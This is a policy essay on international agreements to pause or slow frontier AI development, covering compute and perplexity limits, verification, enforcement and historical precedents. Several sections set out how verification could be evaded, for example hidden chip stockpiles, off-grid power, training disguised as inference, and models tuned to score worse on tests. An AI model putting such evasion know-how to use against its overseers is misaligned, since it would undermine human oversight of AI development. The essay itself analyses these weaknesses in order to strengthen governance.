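Opponents of a temporary pause often argue that companies would keep buying chips and refining their ideas during the pause, then use them all in one enormous training run when it ended. Safety researchers would then face a much stronger model without having studied the ones in between. People call this stock of unused chips and ideas an overhang.

Suppose that during a three-year pause, the chip supply doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The first training run after the pause could then have 216 times as much effective compute as the last one before it (8 times the chips and 27 times the efficiency). The resulting model would be no stronger than developers could have built by that date without the pause, but reaching that level in one step would be dangerous.

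If a pause also limits chip production and research, effective training compute will jump much less when the pause ends. If factories only replaced worn-out chips and efficiency rose 20 percent a year, the first run after a three-year pause would have 1.7 times the effective compute of the last run before it. The MIRI draft allows the two leading governments to cap yearly chip production for a similar reason, because a stockpile would shorten the time a country needs to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. The governments can also raise the training limit gradually. Raising it from 10²⁴ FLOP to Grok 4's level would take three steps of at most tenfold each, with time after each step to examine the new models.

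Gradual release works only while the agreement is in force. If a government withdrew and the agreement collapsed, developers would have no reason to stop at the first step. To prevent this, the draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but only strong enforcement could ensure compliance. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a short pause that does not restrict chip production or research. It is a weaker argument against an agreement that restricts both, but such an agreement is much harder to obtain.

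### What counting training compute leaves out

A limit on training is based on the assumption that most of a model's ability comes from one large, recognisable run. Developers now have several other ways to improve a model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to which attempts succeed. MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, and the 10²³ limit applies when a developer uses it on an older model. But much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which can look from outside like serving customers. A workable rule has to count those operations and stop a company from dividing one long training programme into several permitted runs.

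A company can also use more compute when running the model. OpenAI's first reasoning models showed in 2024 that a model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length. Scher and colleagues regard this as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. Their proposal would not restrict prompting or other methods that leave the trained model unchanged, but the coalition's technical body would watch for new techniques that make old models more capable.

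Existing models might also do research that reduces the compute needed for training. In August 2025, the MIRI group thought current models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much this way, which is partly why it focused on training. Anthropic's later figures on how much of its AI research Claude leads weaken that assumption. An agreement signed now would probably also have to govern how companies use finished models, which the MIRI group concedes would require more invasive controls.

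In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability without needing as much training compute, so a run below the ceiling can benefit from one far above it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and could forbid distillation in them, but smaller runs would have no such check.

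### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead of the compute used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

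Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on text held out of training. The percentages below convert each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
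| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | New capabilities that nobody has identified |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score they will not pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI would base the score on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even when compute stays the same, so this limit would stay effective as algorithms improve, unlike a compute cap. That matters especially if Pachocki is right that AI could help produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "as soon as 2027", as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. But a regulator cannot work out the score from a developer's chip purchases. Someone has to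 measure it on the model during training, and a developer near the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse at predicting the test text.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score may bring larger jumps in ability, so the limit would have to be most precise where the risks are greatest.

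The comparison problem looks the easiest to fix. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and the model scored 0.819. The two companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their scores are directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies that divide text differently could report the score per byte instead of per token.

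Missing later improvements is more serious. On OpenAI's published graph, thezvi notes, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in between came from work after pretraining. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of it. (He adds that the shape of the graph may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens, and the amount of test data was small.)

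Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the measure of pretraining quality, scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-model frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially once a cap left companies no way forward except work after pretraining and they moved their researchers and chips to it.

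No one has said where the limit should be. Pachocki did not propose a first threshold or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The abilities in OpenAI's table were not obvious in advance, and the company doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.70 or whether its current tests would detect them.

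## Whether compliance could be checked and enforced

Governments are unlikely to accept a limit on AI training if they think their rivals will secretly ignore it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into confirming that known data centres do only the work their owners report and ruling out secret data centres. The second task is harder because it means proving that something doesn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this among the basic difficulties, along with a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm a claim may also see enough to copy the work.

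Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually check any project that uses thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent methods for doing so. Three rely on people and three on equipment, much of which nobody has yet built or tested against a determined cheat. Their working paper has not had formal peer review.

### Counting the chips

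The few companies that design and make AI chips know how many they sell and to whom. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario for a US–Chinese agreement, would put auditors from both countries in the chip factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the group expects investigators to find 98.5 percent of these chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, say that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

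Counting chips shows where they are but not how they are being used. It exposes customer lists and production figures, which companies guard but which wouldn't show a rival how to build a better model.

Nobody has yet counted advanced chips well. The United States restricts their sale to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The estimate comes from simulations based on indictments and press investigations. In one case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

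Public records reveal far fewer chips than Epoch's central estimate. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips at about $30,000 each. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which would be roughly 450 more chips at that price. Together they come to less than 0.1 percent of Epoch's estimate.

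Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider better methods for confirming where a chip is, who is using it and what for, and say these could be in place in about a year. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has no reason to help. Under a treaty it would have promised to help, though it might still hide chips. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they want intelligence agencies and police to search for them instead of relying on declarations.

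### Looking for hidden data centres

A large data centre needs a lot of electricity, so investigators can look for unexplained demand on the grid or unexplained generators. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Satellites can also spot construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because company publications don't show enough of what companies are building. Governments can use both methods today without anyone's permission, and neither exposes code or models.

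Both methods work best on the largest sites. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, so a state could power a secret site without using the grid. The amount of computing chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, matching the computing of 100,000 H100s would take only about 12 megawatts. In 2023 the world already had roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of them unrelated to frontier AI. Satellites will not find the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft agreement would regulate, because each draws only about 21 kilowatts, as much as ten kettles.

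### Inspectors in the companies

Choussat and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that the United States and China could verify a slowdown now by placing inspectors in each other's leading AI companies, which they call whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access, but they would not answer to a rival government.

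The proposal relies on records that companies already keep. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records for suspicious activity. They could also check for capabilities research, starting with the jobs that use the most compute. If an agreement restricted recursive self-improvement, they could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop them from launching training runs. They could also test models before and after post-training, which would cover much of the progress that compute caps and perplexity limits miss.

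Checking compliance requires no new technology, but inspectors have to be able to recognise forbidden research. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry's expertise. An inspectorate would compete with AI companies for the same people.

It would also expose almost everything a company knows. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal much of it by hacking, bribing employees or tampering with hardware before delivery. This is a fair point about individual secrets, but theft is incomplete, and a thief often can't tell which of the stolen ideas work, while an inspector with the full experiment logs could. If the agreement later broke down, each government would keep what its inspectors had learned, and the country that had been ahead would lose more.

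### Devices in and around the chips

Checks built into chips could confirm what a data centre is doing without letting a foreign inspector read its code. A chip could log its work for confidential analysis, and some existing chips have related security features. Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss chips that cap the number of operations they perform or stop working unless an authority renews their licence. According to Baker and colleagues, such features would give the clearest view of a chip's activity but still have unsolved technical problems. The countries would also have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult when the chips come from the other side, and they might have to replace chips that prove insecure.

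Other devices would attach to chips that companies already own. A network tap copies the data passing between machines. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price, because relatively little data crosses them. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, and he expects that taps there would need to be phased in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record this internal traffic for later checking, but the device is only a schematic design so far.

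*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors check a random sample of an operator's recorded traffic, rather than all of it, on computers with no outside connection. The operator would have to commit to its records before learning which ones inspectors will choose. If 1 percent of the records contain forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Detection would still depend on the records being complete and on inspectors recognising the violation.

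Inspectors could check whether a site had declared all its computing work by comparing its declarations with physical measurements. A secure cluster would rerun some of the declared calculations to see whether it got the same results, and power meters would indicate whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the site used. Researchers are still testing the measurements in laboratories. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including training hidden in supposed inference. A data centre with thousands of chips, run by someone trying to fool the sensors, would be much harder to check.

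Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware for verification under Plan A would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Distrust between states is therefore a bigger obstacle than cost. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even a suspicion of tampering could make monitoring useless for an agreement. States would then have to show each other all the work on their chips, or switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they are off. The second option would also end the income from existing models.

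### Interviews, whistleblowers and limits on research

A ban on certain kinds of research is the hardest rule to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ideas are worth pursuing, which makes their work easier to notice.

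Investigators can also monitor the people able to advance frontier AI. Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands of them, and he lists 28 ways of monitoring them and their employers. A whistleblower programme could start almost immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers too, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse.

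These methods expose more about individuals than a full inspection does but fewer trade secrets, provided that whistleblowers can report to a secure channel and disclose only the violation. Scher's list includes polygraph tests and monitoring software on work computers, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He warns that some options may prove undesirable on closer study.

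Whether a hidden project is exposed depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person on the project has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance of exposure within a year is 92 percent. With 50 people, it is 22 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a state can isolate a whole team and threaten their families. AI also lets a project use fewer people, and copies of an AI system do not defect or talk to journalists. However, inspectors can monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored humans the same way.

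A legal ban would deter many researchers even if inspectors missed some violations. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

### How soon a hidden project would matter

*Introducing Plan A* argues for an agreement that works even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. Critics of a quick deal say monitoring technology is not yet good enough for such an agreement. Whether auditors would be enough in the meantime depends partly on how large a violation they might miss and how long it would take to do damage.

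The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before a deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. One branch of the scenario assumes 500,000, compared with a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. A member of the group thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered, and is more confident that it would progress slowly.

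The table shows what hidden stocks could do if all the chips worked on a single training run at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format. It includes Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips for comparison, although many different buyers hold those chips.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power needed with H100s | Time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | A year's training, as a multiple of Grok 4's |
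|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 34 minutes | 12 days | 31 |
| 660,000 | 860 MW | 26 minutes | 9 days | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 1,950 MW | 11 minutes | 4 days | 94 |

Under MIRI's draft agreement, each of these projects would break the training limit in less than an hour and would soon have the most heavily trained model in the world. Nobody knows whether 30 or 90 times Grok 4's compute would be enough for superintelligence, but a government that feared that possibility would need to detect any project of this size.

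Under Plan A, the same hidden chips would matter less. The legal projects would keep growing, and about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times as much as the smaller hidden project has. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that could give it a decisive advantage. This assumes the hidden project doesn't catch up through better algorithms, which it could copy from published research, so the plan tries to get most of its progress from larger data centres. A moderate slowdown can tolerate more cheating than a strict halt because the legal projects stay ahead.

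These numbers support Choussat and Khoja on a slowdown of a year or two. A company would need about two months with 100,000 H100s to secretly train a model on Grok 4's scale, so inspectors who read the logs every day should notice in time to stop it. Baker and colleagues also think methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Waiting for cheat-proof technology would delay checks needlessly, since auditors could start work while engineers develop the devices. According to *Introducing Plan A*, these devices would take one to two years to prepare. Baker and colleagues give no such estimate and expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

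Inspectors in known companies are much less useful for finding a secret government project. For that, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip counts, satellites and electricity records. Judging by the smuggling figures, today's counts could miss hundreds of thousands of chips, so these methods would have to improve before an agreement could last for many years.

Getting China's consent is a separate problem. Chatham House writes that China "cannot accept" terms that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Inspectors could probably examine a whole lab without access to the weights, but they could hardly avoid seeing the training processes. Privacy-preserving devices would reduce what China had to reveal, which may be a better reason to develop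 them than their ability to detect cheating.

Governments can also change their positions. Choussat and Khoja think that mass unemployment or dangerous weapons made with AI could lead both governments to negotiate, and Chatham House also expects serious cooperation only after a crisis. A crisis would leave little time to prepare, so it would be worthwhile to recruit and train inspectors beforehand, even if neither government has yet agreed to admit them.

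### Enforcement

Within a country, regulators ordinarily act on the violations that inspectors detect. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to taxation, where employers withhold some tax in advance and officials recover unpaid tax later. A regulator could refuse a licence before a training run, then fine the data centre or seize its chips if the run went ahead anyway.

MIRI's draft would first pressure other countries through diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. It would also deny countries outside the agreement any AI chips and chip-making equipment that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. This hurts most countries' AI projects without military action, but it works less well against a country that has already stockpiled chips or can make its own.

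If these measures failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, partly to keep such action rare. Members would still have to assist with reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not obstruct them. The draft also treats any unauthorised AI work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. However, a mistake could have terrible consequences if the response were an airstrike.

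False accusations are likely when violations are rare. Suppose one of 500 data centres is cheating, and a monitoring method catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sites. It will flag about five honest sites on average, so a flagged site has only a 15 percent chance of being guilty. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also flags the site, the chance rises to 94 percent. This is a strong argument for using several kinds of verification, and for sending inspectors before anyone considers force. A country's refusal to admit them is evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation system treats refusals this way, and they suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal a breach in its own right.

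Enforcing the rules against the United States or China would be much harder. They would be the first members of the draft's executive council, and no outside body could compel either of them. Each would have to rely on what it could do to the other, such as cutting off chip supplies, sabotaging projects or leaving the agreement. These threats might deter open cheating, because both countries would lose the protection of the agreement.

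### Power over the enforcers

A body that can find and shut down every large cluster of AI chips would be very powerful. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, expose sensitive data and hinder innovation. A government might use inspection records to help its own companies, or use the search for forbidden research as a pretext to watch its critics. Improved lie detectors would help treaty inspectors, but they would also be useful to secret police.

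If chips stop working without a renewed licence, whoever controls the licences could switch off a rival's AI-dependent hospitals, businesses and military systems. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would slow enforcement, and a suspected cheat that is one of the parties could veto its own punishment. Keeping verification separate from enforcement avoids some of this problem, because a network tap can reveal a violation without giving the inspector the power to turn anything off.

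The threat to civil liberties also depends on the scope of the rules. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips, which would leave out small companies and most university research. MIRI's thresholds would cover much smaller clusters, and its research restrictions would apply to individuals. A halt would need closer monitoring as algorithms improve, so the threat would grow the longer the halt lasted.

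Rodriguez and Cox explain that Plan A has no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies were doing. The MIRI draft gives its two-member council more authority over everyone else, though it allows the council to expand. Smaller countries would have good reason to object to either arrangement if it let the United States and China decide who could own advanced chips.

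Scher and colleagues list extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of AI itself, and one company or state that won an unrestricted race might face fewer checks than a treaty body would. This is a reason to accept some risk from an enforcement body, but not to give it every power it asks for. An agreement that lasted only a few years could probably work without policing research worldwide, which would take much more authority than counting chips and inspecting large data centres.

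## What earlier cases of restrained technology show

Scientists, companies and governments have tried to hold back powerful technologies before, with mixed results. The table compares seven attempts, including some that failed.

| Case | Who could build it | Visibility to outsiders | What it was worth | Who enforced the limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Molecular biology laboratories | Low | Great scientific promise, no products yet | Scientists, then their main US funder | Seven-month pause, then research under safety rules |
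| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with others a few years behind | High for bomb tests, lower for factories | Enormous military value | A proposed UN authority | No agreement; arms race |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Industrial states | High for tests and large plants | Enormous military value | International inspectors and the great powers | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | States with capable laboratories | Very low | Doubtful military value | No inspectorate | Huge secret Soviet programme |
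| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few chemical companies | High, through air samples | Large sales, but replaceable products | Governments, partly through trade bans | Near-complete phase-out |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Skilled laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Small market | National laws and scientific norms | No confirmed cloned baby; three known gene-edited children |
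| Boeing 737 Max, 2011–19 | Boeing | Low until the crashes | A core product | US regulator, partly through Boeing's own staff | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

### Self-restraint, with and without money at stake

By 1973, biologists could splice DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some feared accidentally creating a new disease. On 26 July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

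The pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment and deferred only the most dangerous, such as copying toxin genes. In mid-1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so it could punish violators by withholding money. The 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months was not backed by a funder with that power.

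The biologists could also make their work safer by breeding weakened bacteria. One containment level required strains of which only one cell in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable test. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their proposed halt is that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, but people could argue for a long time about whether that record was good enough.

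In 1975 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that Asilomar's approach would work on later controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. He also thought it mattered that the scientists raised the alarm themselves and reached a decision before a permanent opposition could form. The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over the following 30 years with no documented harm to public health.

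Companies soon took over most of the work, and the NIH guidelines did not bind those without federal grants. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city of Cambridge, near Boston, imposed a three-month moratorium in 1976 and then its own safety rules. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations. Biotechnology companies came to prefer towns with rules, because clear rules made it less likely that frightened residents would block a laboratory after investors had paid for it. Commercial pressure is therefore compatible with restrictions that let the work continue, but it is much harder to reconcile with a rule that stops companies from selling their main product.

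Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case in which competition undermined self-regulation. Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient rival in 2010, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the Max without paying for simulator training. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Boeing downplayed new software that could push the plane's nose down. The software activated wrongly on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed.

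The Federal Aviation Administration regulated Boeing but had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The case mainly shows the danger of relying on inspectors who depend on the company they inspect. The same problem could arise with embedded evaluators if AI companies chose and paid them.

Even without much commercial pressure, scientific norms may not stop everyone. In 2015, some of the scientists behind Asilomar helped call for a halt to germline editing, which makes changes to embryos' DNA that the resulting children can pass on. *Trust in Science* describes Asilomar as a powerful precedent for that call because many people regard it as a success. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. As far as anyone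 knows, no clinic has made a business of germline editing.

There have been no confirmed violations of the restrictions on human cloning, but people have also had little reason to break them. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such a low success rate.

### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States considered giving up its atomic monopoly less than a year after Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes this openness to fear of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the atomic scientists. A State Department report of March 1946 assumed that inspections would not be enough. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with military uses. The plants would be spread across several countries, so that no country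 would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, made it harder to accept. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything comparable. The Soviet counter-proposal put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws.

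In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, since the two sides distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and were soon negotiating mostly for propaganda. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Still, the dispute about who goes first could easily recur with AI. The leading country wants to inspect its rival before giving up its lead, while the trailing country wants that lead gone before it opens its laboratories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one argument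 that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China's dismissal of pacing as a "Cold War tactic" suggests that it already suspects pacing would do this.

Secrecy did not keep the American lead for long either. Hatz describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which had far stronger security than an ordinary company. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, because leaked ideas would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for it.

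The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, let five countries that already had the bomb keep their weapons, but they had to promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Eisenhower had offered the core of this bargain in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, as *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) recounts. One explanation in Hatz's review is that the superpowers could agree on the treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

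Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aim to notice within about a month if that much goes missing in a form ready for weapons use. For two decades they concentrated on declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme, and the outside world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it.

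President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb probably all helped keep the number low.

But it did not slow the leaders. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 weapons. A similar AI agreement would stop other countries from building AGI while the United States and China carried on, so it would do little to slow development at the frontier.

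Accounting for chips would also be less effective than accounting for plutonium. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a finished AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

### Germ weapons and CFCs

President Nixon abandoned the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* partly credits the biologist Matthew Meselson, a campaigner against such weapons and a friend of Henry Kissinger. The decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

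Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the Biological Weapons Convention a remarkable achievement. They write that it has 188 member states and that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the 50 years since. Judging the treaty by the absence of attacks is generous, because it also bans making the weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

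In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson at first found this plausible. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site. By then a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme, and President Yeltsin had acknowledged it.

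This history should lower expectations that whistleblowers will expose secret projects in closed societies. If the programme averaged 20,000 people over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected in 1989, it produced one senior defector in 300,000 person-years. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing the project, one that size would probably have been exposed within a week.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were much easier to monitor. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, at first required industrial countries to halve their production and use. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every UN member has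 joined, and countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls.

Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the replacements. By contrast, a frontier AI company that stopped improving its models would put most of its business at risk.

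Many substitutes for CFCs were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, although cheap substitutes often get the credit for its success. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when it seemed likely again. The prospect of regulation therefore helped to create the substitutes that made limiting CFCs affordable. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and a fund helped poorer countries convert their factories.

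Air samples can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs without factory inspections. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. An AI training run leaves no trace in the air, but a large one uses enough electricity to be noticeable.

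### Valuable technologies that people declined to use

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, has looked for cases in which someone could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, then choose promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations, covering geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists CFCs and human genetic engineering, which the group has not investigated.

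Some technologies have been held back despite large potential gains. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year and would cost a thousandth as much. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Deliberate infection trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the boards that approve medical research expect blame for a trial that goes wrong and little credit for one that saves lives.

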